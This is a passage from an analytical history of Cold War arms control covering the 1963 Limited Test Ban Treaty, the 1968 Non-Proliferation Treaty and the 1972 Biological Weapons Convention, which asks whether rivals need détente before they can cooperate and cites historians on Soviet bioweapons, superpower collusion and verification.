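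The Berlin crisis of 1961 had the opposite result. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, consider it more dangerous than the Cuban crisis because both superpowers had vital interests in Berlin. Yet the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing during the crisis, and Kennedy felt he had to respond. "They had spit in our eye three times," he said after the third Soviet test. Fear of war can make a government want to look strong rather than reach an agreement.

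### Small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a solution to this problem in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One government takes a conciliatory step on its own, small enough to reverse safely but clear enough for its rival to notice. If the rival responds in kind, the first government takes a larger step. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy was familiar with the book and that the strategy worked in 1963. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment."

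In Osgood's proposal, cooperation comes first and leads to détente, the reverse of Payne's sequence. The steps work by changing what each government believes about the other. Suppose Khrushchev thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Kennedy sincerely wants to ease the rivalry. If a sincere president would take a certain step 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 40 percent of the time, seeing that step should raise Khrushchev's estimate to 33 percent. If an insincere president would take it only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 67 percent. A step that requires no risk or sacrifice therefore builds little trust, because an insincere government would take it too.

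Kennedy gave up fairly little by promising not to test in the atmosphere. Neither superpower had exploded a weapon there since the end of 1962, and the United States could resume whenever another country did. Because atmospheric testing had already stopped, the Soviet pause that followed is weak evidence that Moscow was responding to the speech. Kennedy's aides had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand, according to the website Russia Matters, and Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks. Kennedy's appeal to voters to rethink the Cold War may have impressed Khrushchev more than the promise did, because it carried some political risk.

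The timing still supports Osgood's view. Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban for years, then proposed one three weeks after the speech. Both governments later announced cuts in production of weapons material. Etzioni thought the process stalled in the autumn of 1963 because hopes had risen too fast, West Germany and other allies were objecting, and an American election was approaching.

The moratorium of 1958 was an earlier trial of the same idea. Moscow stopped testing on its own, and within five months Eisenhower had offered to do the same, although neither side trusted the other. But either government could also end the moratorium on its own, and when one resumed testing in 1961, the other followed just as readily. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the theory, observes that the arms race was itself a series of unilateral steps, each answering the last. Osgood's method can start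 cooperation between enemies, but a treaty makes it harder for them to abandon it.

### A settlement over Germany

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the test ban was part of a larger bargain. In his view, Germany, and above all the prospect of German nuclear weapons, was the central problem of the Cold War, and a fairly stable peace took shape only when the two sides resolved it. *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975*, a chapter in the Cambridge history edited by Leffler and Westad (2010), sets out the terms Kennedy wanted. The United States would accept the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

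A test ban suited this bargain because it would make it harder for a country that signed to develop a bomb, and West Germany did sign. The historian Francis Gavin, quoted by the Strauss Center (2013), described the treaty as a way for the superpowers to signal "that they respected each other's status quo." West Germany's reaction fits this reading. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer complained bitterly that Washington had not consulted him. Time's report *Cold War* from that summer described fears in Bonn that the treaty and a non-aggression pact would raise East Germany's standing and make reunification less likely.

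Of the four explanations, this one gives the most support to the claim that rivals must mend their relations first. If Trachtenberg is right, the superpowers could limit their tests because they had already stopped fighting over the issue that divided them most. Wenger and Suri partly agree. They think both governments tacitly accepted the division of Europe after the Berlin Wall went up, and they call the result the "little détente" of 1963.

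The dates are a problem for this argument. The Wall went up in August 1961, but the Soviet Union broke the moratorium the next month and sent missiles to Cuba a year later. According to the Cambridge chapter, Moscow saw Kennedy's concessions as a sign of fear and kept the Berlin crisis going to see what else it could get. That would explain why there was no treaty in 1961, but something else must have changed Soviet minds by 1963.

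The two governments had also not settled the question of German nuclear weapons when they signed. The United States was still promoting the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear missiles that would include West Germany. The Soviet government strongly opposed the plan. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. The agreement on NATO's nuclear arrangements, which CNA dates to 1964–1966, became the basis for the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The test ban may have helped the two sides toward a German settlement, but it cannot have depended on an unfinished one. At most it depended on a tacit understanding about Berlin.

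### Holding back China

In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. He expected China to be America's chief opponent from the late 1960s onward. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show how far his administration pursued this goal.

Moscow had helped China's nuclear program until 1959, when the two countries' alliance began to break down. Kennedy hoped to use the split. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to accept a test ban, ranging from propaganda and blockades to sabotage, air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought force would be unrealistic for the United States alone and much more effective with Soviet help, but they doubted Moscow would give it.

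In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained about the Multilateral Force instead. On July 15, the day the Moscow talks opened, Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would "take Soviet action or … accept U.S. action" against the Chinese program. Khrushchev was not interested. He said he could not isolate China while France also refused to sign, and that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

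Bundy later dismissed these discussions as mere talk, and some historians doubt that Kennedy had a military strike in mind when he wrote of "action." But Burr and Richelson show that by December 1963 the Joint Chiefs had drawn up a plan for conventional air attacks on Chinese nuclear sites, and the CIA had discussed commando raids with Taiwan. Yet a State Department study that autumn concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia.

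This explanation does not require détente. Two rivals can cooperate because they share an opponent, and any improvement in their relations is a by-product. The explanation also fits the timing of the treaty. In July 1963 a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for bitter talks about communist doctrine, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted a test ban to isolate Beijing. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call China to account when China tested its first bomb.

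But Khrushchev would not join the United States in coercing China, though he was willing to embarrass it. A limited ban was also poorly suited to stopping the Chinese program, because China could refuse to sign, or sign and still test underground. Kennedy's advisers knew this and "believed it was worth a try." Their hope of stopping China's program is a better explanation of why the United States wanted a treaty than of why the Soviet Union accepted this one.

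### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

The United States had been willing to sign a limited ban since 1959, apart from some hesitation about its own tests, so the main question is why the Soviet government accepted one in the summer of 1963. The German settlement is the weakest explanation, because nothing important about Germany changed that June. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably made Khrushchev more willing to negotiate, and it helps explain the secret letters. Kennedy's speech and the quarrel with China both came just before Khrushchev's decision, and there is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

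A simpler possibility is that Khrushchev agreed to a limited ban because it was the only kind still available. By the summer of 1963 he had completed a large series of tests and had learned that he could not get a complete ban without admitting more inspectors than he would tolerate. He told Harriman and Hailsham that a limited ban would satisfy world opinion. Most of the evidence about his motives comes from American officials who were guessing at them, so minutes of the Soviet leadership's discussions in June 1963 could change this account.

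None of these answers requires a sustained easing of tension before the decision. In April relations were bad enough that American officials saw little hope of a treaty, and Khrushchev made his offer on July 2. At most there had been a thaw of a few weeks, and the treaty negotiations were a large part of it. The treaty therefore counts strongly against the view that rivals need political détente before they can limit their weapons. It counts less against Sears, who cared about shifts in the balance of power. The United States was well ahead in 1963, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had told Kennedy the year before that a test ban would help preserve that lead.

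### Fallout, opinion and national advantage

The treaty also refutes the strict claim, but only if both governments saw a threat to all humanity. In public they spoke as if they did. Kennedy called the treaty "a victory for mankind," and Khrushchev praised it in similar terms.

In private, American leaders more often discussed fallout as a threat to the country's reputation. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," and he saw a moratorium as a way to put the Russians on the spot. Dulles worried about American "moral isolation." Kennedy asked in 1962 whether the Nevada tests could be done without a mushroom cloud that someone might photograph.

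Eisenhower and Kennedy were more worried about an arms race and the spread of the bomb. Eisenhower told a critic of the moratorium in 1958 that continued testing "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and called this the greatest possible danger. Soviet leaders also worried about the bomb spreading, at least to West Germany. Even so, when McNamara defended a complete ban to his colleagues, he compared the risks "to the United States" with and without one. This concern for national security led to restraint, as it had in Antarctica.

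The campaigns against fallout come closer to a macrosecuritization. Millions of people accepted that the tests endangered everyone, and their governments had to respond, even though the leaders were more concerned about rivals, allies and votes. The case is therefore a partial counterexample to the strict claim. Enemies cooperated against a danger that crossed borders, but there is little evidence that their leaders agreed it threatened human survival.

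Both governments could also believe the treaty favored their own side. McNamara told Adenauer that the United States would keep nuclear technology that Moscow could never acquire. But the Joint Chiefs thought Moscow was ahead in very large weapons, which were hard to test underground. Each side kept a lead it valued, so neither had to accept a clear relative loss.

### What the treaty stopped

The three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again. The amount of radioactive carbon in the Northern Hemisphere's air, which the tests had roughly doubled, soon began to fall. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health. It also lasted when relations worsened during the Vietnam War and the early 1980s.

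But the superpowers kept testing underground. The United States carried out well over 600 more explosions by 1992 and the Soviet Union more than 450 by 1990. The United States also spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion over thirty years on ships, aircraft and laboratories to stay ready to quickly resume atmospheric testing, which was one of the Joint Chiefs' conditions. Both countries went on to build larger and more accurate missile forces. In The New York Review of Books (1970), I. F. Stone called disarmament negotiations a theater of delusion and the treaty its outstanding example.

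In the following years, 108 countries signed the treaty, but France and China refused. By Burr and Montford's count, France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964, and tested 22 more in the atmosphere by 1980.

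## The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the number of countries with nuclear weapons, is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that rivals must mend their relations before they cooperate. It concerned the weapons at the center of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its main articles in late 1966, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. They signed it on July 1, 1968, along with dozens of other governments. Seven weeks later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, but neither superpower abandoned the treaty.

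### What each side promised

The treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help other countries make them. Article II forbids all other members to accept nuclear weapons or build them. Those members must also admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that nobody diverts material from peaceful reactors into bombs.

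In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. These promises are uneven because inspectors can measure a country's uranium but not whether a superpower is negotiating in good faith. Burma, India and Romania wanted the treaty to include concrete steps toward disarmament, but both superpowers refused, according to a once-confidential history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA).

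The superpowers described the treaty's purpose differently. Jonathan Hunt's history *The Nuclear Club* recounts two speeches at the United Nations on April 26, 1968. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, named three aims: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, sharing peaceful nuclear energy, and disarmament. That afternoon Vasily Kuznetsov, who had led the Soviet delegation at the Antarctic conference, said the main aim was to close every channel through which more countries might get nuclear weapons. Scholars still disagree about whether the treaty was a grand bargain or a way to keep more countries out of the nuclear club.

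### The compromise of 1966

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union interpreted it differently, as Robert Lambert explains in the State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*. The United States thought it allowed the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that had already complicated the test ban talks. The Soviet Union thought any such fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. At the end of 1964, Gromyko warned that Moscow would regard creating the fleet as a hostile act.

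President Johnson had decided that April to keep working for the fleet, which made the treaty a lower priority. William Foster, the director of ACDA, warned in 1965 that the United States might end up with neither the fleet nor the treaty. The draft treaty that the United States presented that August banned transfers of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear country, which left room for a fleet owned jointly by several countries. The Soviet draft of September banned any non-nuclear country from sharing in the ownership, control or use of the weapons, even through an alliance.

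By the summer of 1966, ACDA had concluded that the fleet was dead, and none of Johnson's senior arms control advisers thought it essential to protect. Washington was still unwilling to say so in public. Gromyko and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, discussed the problem in New York that September. A Soviet summary of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), records Gromyko asking repeatedly whether the treaty would forbid transfers to alliances. Foster told Gromyko that naming alliances would "rub salt in the wound," because it would openly ban the fleet. Foster suggested forbidding transfers to anyone "whomsoever," which would cover an alliance without mentioning one.

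Gromyko proposed the other half of the solution, that the treaty should list only what it prohibited. In December the negotiators settled on a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever," which ruled out the fleet. But the treaty did not mention American weapons on allied soil or nuclear planning within NATO, so both could continue. The United States gave up a plan it no longer much wanted, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections to NATO arrangements that it had little chance of ending.

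Washington had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording. The West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, attacked Foster in public. To calm the allies, the United States wrote down its interpretation of the first two articles and gave Moscow a copy in April 1967. Under this interpretation, the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not missiles, and would cease to apply once the allies decided to go to war. The Soviet negotiator replied only that unilateral interpretations did not bind his government.

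Inspection took longer to settle, but the main dispute was no longer between the superpowers' security services. Khrushchev's successors could support inspection under this treaty because it would take place in other countries. The members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own inspectors, and Washington spent much of 1967 mediating between them and Moscow.

### Vietnam and Czechoslovakia

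| Date | The treaty | US–Soviet relations |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1965 | The United States still gives priority to the NATO fleet. | American aircraft bomb North Vietnam while Premier Alexei Kosygin is visiting it. Mobs attack the American embassy in Moscow. |
| August–September 1965 | The two governments present rival drafts. | The American ambassador reports a Soviet "freeze" on relations. |
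| September–December 1966 | The negotiators agree on Articles I and II. | The freeze continues, with exceptions. |
| June–August 1967 | Moscow hesitates for two months, then both governments present identical drafts. | War breaks out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Johnson and Kosygin meet at Glassboro, New Jersey, but settle little. |
| July 1, 1968 | Governments sign the treaty. | Johnson and Kosygin announce talks on strategic arms. |
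| August 20, 1968 | The US Senate has not yet voted. | Soviet-led forces invade Czechoslovakia. |
| March 13, 1969 | The Senate gives its consent. | The arms talks have not begun. |
| November 24, 1969 | President Nixon ratifies the treaty. | The arms talks began earlier that month. |
| March 5, 1970 | The treaty enters into force. | Détente is beginning. |

The Vietnam War did create hostility between the two governments. Kosygin was "completely negative" and "at times insulting" when Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban, visited him in July 1965. But State Department historians write that American diplomats in Moscow called the freeze "controlled" because Soviet leaders made exceptions for agreements they considered overwhelmingly in their interest. The Press reported in *Gromyko, Johnson Talk On A-Spread* (1966) that Gromyko only shrugged when reporters asked him about Vietnam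 after he discussed the treaty with Johnson that October. According to ACDA, the war also had little effect because nobody was using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and nuclear weapons were what the two governments mainly wanted to negotiate about.

The Vietnam War did obstruct talks on the superpowers' own forces. In March 1967 the United States proposed that talks on strategic arms begin in Moscow the next month, and the Soviet government did not answer. At Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson he saw no chance of disarmament while the fighting continued in Vietnam and the Middle East. Yet two months later his government presented a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bad relations therefore delayed an agreement to limit the superpowers' arsenals that year, but did not hold up a treaty limiting those of other countries.

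The invasion of Czechoslovakia had a similarly uneven effect, delaying arms talks longer than it delayed American ratification of the treaty. On August 19, 1968, the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad, and the next day Kosygin proposed that arms talks open in Geneva on September 30. The White House planned to announce the visit on August 21, but Soviet-led troops crossed the border the night before, and Johnson put off the announcement. He tried for months to revive the meeting, until President-elect Nixon let Moscow know that he objected. The arms talks began more than a year late. Ratification was delayed because many senators did not want to approve a treaty with Moscow that autumn. The Senate gave its consent in March 1969, according to the Bureau of Nonproliferation's copy of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

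The treaty's terms survived unchanged. In November 1968 Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that Moscow still wanted a summit, partly to advance the treaty. The Antarctic Treaty had survived the U-2 incident in much the same way.

### Keeping the bomb from others

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded. Coe and Vaynman chose this word because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of other states. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have the bomb. After France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became less obedient, both superpowers lost interest in helping anyone else get them.

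Coe and Vaynman combine the two usual accounts of the treaty, the grand bargain and the closed club. Suppose twenty countries could build a bomb, forcing each one to stop takes 5 units of effort, and the two superpowers split the work equally. Each superpower would put in up to 30 units to stop all twenty, but forcing them all would take 50 units from each. If seventeen of the countries would willingly go without the bomb as long as their neighbors did, the superpowers would need to force only three, which would take 7.5 units from each superpower. The seventeen would keep to this bargain only if they expected someone to stop the other three, so the voluntary bargain and the coercion support each other.

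Both superpowers had to take part in the treaty. If the United States alone had pressed a country to give up its nuclear program, the Soviet Union could have offered that country protection or armed a client state of its own.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with the history of the negotiations and a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) describes evidence that the two superpowers responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, put pressure on states that held out, and withheld help from those that wanted a bomb.

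The diplomatic records also show that Rusk asked Gromyko to keep the September talks secret because he had not told America's allies what he was proposing. He asked the Soviets to leave out of the official record a remark that the United States had its own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons, but the Soviet summary includes it. In May 1968, Hunt reports, Kuznetsov urged Goldberg to use American "bargaining power" on reluctant governments in Latin America, Africa and Western Europe. Most of the countries best able to build a bomb were American allies or partners, so the Soviet Union was asking its main enemy to pressure that enemy's own friends.

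The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to destroy the United States came first. It forced both governments to accept the division of Europe and stabilize it, and their effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was partly a result of this. In his view, Moscow's main worry was always Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG," meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

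Later events partly support Nuti. Rivalry did not prevent the treaty, but it weakened enforcement. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it, because West Germany had already signed the treaty and India was a useful counterweight to China. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program because it needed Pakistan's help. *A subtle call to greatness* argues more generally that a world with two superpowers gave holdouts chances to escape pressure from either one.

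The treaty has still had considerable success. Hunt counts a net increase of only four nuclear-armed countries since 1968. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that competition among the United States, Russia and China was eroding the cooperation that this record depended on.

Cooperation of this kind requires little goodwill, because two rivals can both gain by keeping a weapon from third parties. The United States and China might gain in the same way by keeping dangerous AI from non-state groups. Such cooperation also avoids much of the worry that one rival will gain more than the other. Under the treaty, neither superpower had to give up a weapon that the other kept, and most of the sacrifice fell on countries that had no bomb.

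### A danger to humanity or a closed club

The treaty's preamble, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" and states that the spread of nuclear weapons would make such a war more likely. A good argument for this is that five nuclear-armed countries form ten pairs that might fight each other, whereas fifteen would form 105.

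Leaders sometimes spoke this way in private. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966) records Rusk telling Gromyko that five nuclear powers were too many. Gromyko answered that "even one was one too many." Rusk agreed and praised Bernard Baruch for having seen this twenty years earlier. These remarks were easy to make because neither man was offering to disarm.

American officials more often described the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to their own country's position. The Gilpatric Committee (1965), which advised Johnson after the Chinese test, called it an increasingly grave threat to the security of the United States, though it added that the danger affected all countries. Rusk told the Soviets that the United States opposed the spread for reasons one might even call narrow. In May 1968, Rostow told American officers more bluntly that the State Department had presented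 the treaty as an exercise in détente, "a good deed in a naughty world," but that the superpowers' real shared interest was in halting "the potential diffusion of power."

The two motives can coexist, since a government may sincerely fear nuclear war and also enjoy being one of the few with nuclear weapons. But a government that mainly feared for humanity would have worried about its own thousands of warheads as well as a possible Indian bomb. In 1966 and 1967, both superpowers were adding to their forces and refusing to tie the treaty to any specific limit on them. The Soviet Union's tolerance of an Indian bomb also fits a national fear of Germany better than a fear for humanity.

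The treaty is therefore a partial counterexample to the strict claim. The leaders knew that the danger it concerned could kill much of humanity, but they acted mainly on the part that came from other countries. The treaty is stronger evidence against Gray's paradox, because two governments with strong reasons to fight each other agreed on rules about their most important weapons.

### The argument for détente

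Defenders of the claim can reply that relations were stable in Europe, the region that mattered for a treaty mostly about West Germany. Moscow and Washington were enemies in Southeast Asia, but after the crises over Berlin both had tacitly accepted Europe's division, and ACDA noted a recent relaxation of tension there. If the Soviets had still been trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin, the United States would have found it much harder to give up a NATO fleet meant to reassure the Germans.

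Those who think such cooperation requires détente can also point to the prospect of talks on strategic arms. Non-nuclear governments wanted evidence that the superpowers would restrain themselves, and Johnson announced the talks on the day the treaty was signed. *Into the bargain*, Hunt's doctoral dissertation, describes détente as one of the standard explanations of the treaty but disputes that explanation.

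The argument about Europe is the stronger of the two. The superpowers agreed on Articles I and II in December 1966, when they had barely begun to discuss strategic arms talks, and Kosygin did not agree to hold the talks until June 1968. The prospect of talks may have helped to win signatures, but it cannot explain the compromise that made the treaty possible. The understanding over Europe existed by 1966, but it was incomplete because Moscow still feared a German bomb. The treaty helped the two governments settle that question.

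This case is also hard to reconcile with Sears's version of the claim, though he counted it as a success. The balance of power was shifting during the negotiations. ACDA warned in 1965 that a continued arms race would put the United States at a disadvantage within a few years, though the CIA questioned this. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, still claimed American superiority but admitted that the Soviet Union could inflict unacceptable damage in a war. The shift did not block the treaty, probably because the treaty left both superpowers free to keep building.

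## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during détente. They signed it on April 10, 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, met in Moscow. It bans weapons that use disease or toxins, the poisons that living things produce. While diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge secret program to make these weapons. Because the treaty was negotiated during détente, the case cannot show whether rivals need détente to cooperate, but the Soviet program helps show whether détente is enough.

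### Nixon's renunciation

On November 25, 1969, eight days after the superpowers opened their talks on strategic arms, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. Early the next year he gave up toxins as well. The military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a research summary from CISSM, a center at the University of Maryland.

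Nixon publicly warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics. His administration also had more practical reasons for renouncing them. Officials doubted that disease was much use on a battlefield, since it acts slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

They also seem to have feared that poorer countries would want biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes these weapons as a feared "poor man's atomic bomb," which hostile governments could build cheaply to offset American nuclear forces. It says Nixon gave up biological weapons partly to persuade those governments that such weapons were not worth having. The article calls this message misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale. It also mentions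 the heavy criticism, at home and abroad, of American herbicide use in the Vietnam War.

The United States therefore gave up little and stood to gain if other countries followed. This was a conciliatory step in Osgood's terms, but it required little sacrifice, and Moscow had no reliable way to confirm that the Americans had taken it.

### Moscow accepts a separate treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and keep them. In 1969 Britain presented a draft treaty that would ban biological weapons outright and leave chemical weapons for later. The Soviet government objected that diplomats had always dealt with the two together. It warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats. Many nonaligned countries also opposed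 the separation.

On March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union dropped its objection and presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. That spring, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Henry Kissinger told Nixon that Moscow had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation. He added that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone. The two governments presented identical drafts in August. On December 16 the UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's UN introduction to the convention.

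Détente probably explains the timing of the Soviet change. Moscow presented its draft in March, on the day a Communist Party congress opened, at which Brezhnev set out a "peace program" of agreements with the West. A more cynical explanation is that Soviet leaders gave up nothing by proposing the treaty because they did not intend to keep it. They ordered the new weapons program the same year, but we cannot tell from the dates alone whether they were already planning to cheat in March.

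Relations were still far from friendly. Less than two weeks before the signing, North Vietnam launched a major offensive with Soviet weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* has a chapter on US–Soviet diplomacy during the offensive. The signing went ahead, and nine days later Kissinger left on a secret trip to Moscow. According to the State Department, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin had earlier pressed Kissinger to decide whether Nixon would attend the ceremony. His persistence suggests that Moscow valued the treaty partly as a display of good relations.

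### A ban that nobody could check

The convention forbids governments to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire disease agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Governments must destroy any they have and may not pass them to anyone else.

The ban depends on purpose because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The consultants who designed the 1946 atomic energy plan had faced a similar problem with uranium plants, but biological plants are even harder to identify. Smithson explains in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that they have few distinctive external features, which limits the usefulness of satellites, and that telling peaceful work from military work is barely easier inside.

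The treaty has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating may consult it directly or complain to the UN Security Council. *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001) points out that a permanent member could use its veto to stop an investigation of itself or a friend. Sweden and other neutral countries had wanted the Council to begin fact-finding without a veto, but they failed to change the text.

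American officials accepted these limits knowingly. Kissinger told Nixon that on-site inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR." Since biological weapons were of "questionable utility," all the agencies considered a complaint procedure adequate. He also wrote that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site inspection. According to CISSM's summary, the British draft did, but Kissinger's account dates from the negotiations and is probably more reliable.

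The agencies' reasoning held only if Moscow also thought the weapons were of little use. Soviet military leaders had begun to lose interest in them in the late 1960s, as their nuclear forces grew. According to Smithson, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Kremlin, changed their minds by arguing that new biotechnology could produce much better weapons. By 1971 the two governments had reached opposite conclusions about whether the weapons were useful.

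### Biopreparat

The Soviet program grew alongside the treaty:

| Date | The convention | The Soviet program |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Moscow accepts a separate treaty in March. The General Assembly approves the text in December. | The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers order a modern weapons program. CISSM dates the approval to the end of the year. |
| 1972 | Governments sign in April. | The Council of Ministers creates a secret committee to supervise the work. |
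| 1973 | The US Senate has not yet given its consent. | A joint decree establishes Biopreparat. |
| March 1975 | The treaty enters into force. | The program is now illegal and continues to expand. |
| April 1979 | Governments are due to review the treaty the next year. | Anthrax escapes from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. |
| 1987 | The treaty still has no inspectors. | Mikhail Gorbachev approves a five-year plan costing about $1 billion. |

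Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization, and many of its sites made medicines and veterinary products, which hid their military purpose. Smithson, who visited 16 Soviet facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, estimates that the whole program employed about 65,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat, across 40 to 50 sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes Soviet capabilities far beyond those of any other known program.

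Managers at Biopreparat recruited young scientists to study diseases and told some of them that the work was a defense against an aggressive American program. Only the few employees with higher clearance learned that their own program was offensive. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, later described biological weapons as a surprise advantage over the United States that cost "pennies on the dollar" compared with other arms.

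The story about an American program was partly a cover, but some Soviet officials believed it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for a history of the Soviet program. They concluded that officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

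If they are right, the lack of verification both hid the Soviet program from the United States and left Soviet officials without good evidence that the American program had ended. Inspections might have reassured them, although deeply suspicious officials could have assumed that the real work was happening elsewhere.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed illegal sales of contaminated meat.

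The United States did not believe the Soviet explanation that the victims had eaten bad meat. Defectors reported a disease of the lungs, which would suggest that the victims had breathed in spores, whereas bad meat causes an intestinal form. By 1981 Washington had formally questioned Moscow three times in what Sims calls a "dialogue of the deaf." The Soviet government repeated its explanation and considered that it had fulfilled its duty to consult.

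The United States could also have asked for a meeting of experts from all the member states, a right the treaty's members had agreed on in March 1980. Sims thinks Washington should have used this procedure in 1981, but no country did until 1997, when Cuba brought a complaint against the United States. The experts could not have entered the Soviet plant without permission, but they might have exposed the weakness of the official Soviet explanation.

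Détente had collapsed by then, and the superpowers were accusing each other of violations. Washington also alleged that toxin weapons had been used in Indochina, while Moscow questioned the American biodefense program. Sims observes that the accusations were neither proven nor retracted. Governments can agree on strong verification most easily when relations are good, but they need it most after relations sour. The parties to the convention had agreed on almost nothing that could settle a serious dispute.

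### A smallpox weapon

The Soviet Union was also developing a smallpox weapon while it supplied vaccine to the eradication campaign. Smithson lists smallpox among the diseases the Ministry of Defense tested on animals at its open-air site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The plan Gorbachev approved in 1987, seven years after the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, included more capacity to produce the virus. Eradication had made such a weapon more dangerous because countries had stopped vaccinating their people.

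Much of this evidence comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992. Defectors sometimes exaggerate, and Soviet records remain largely closed. A 1971 smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, provides some separate evidence. Ten people caught the disease and three died, and the Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the WHO. Thirty years later Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet health official, said a weapons test had infected someone on a passing research ship. Soviet investigators at the time of the outbreak had traced the infection to an ordinary source, so the cause remains disputed.

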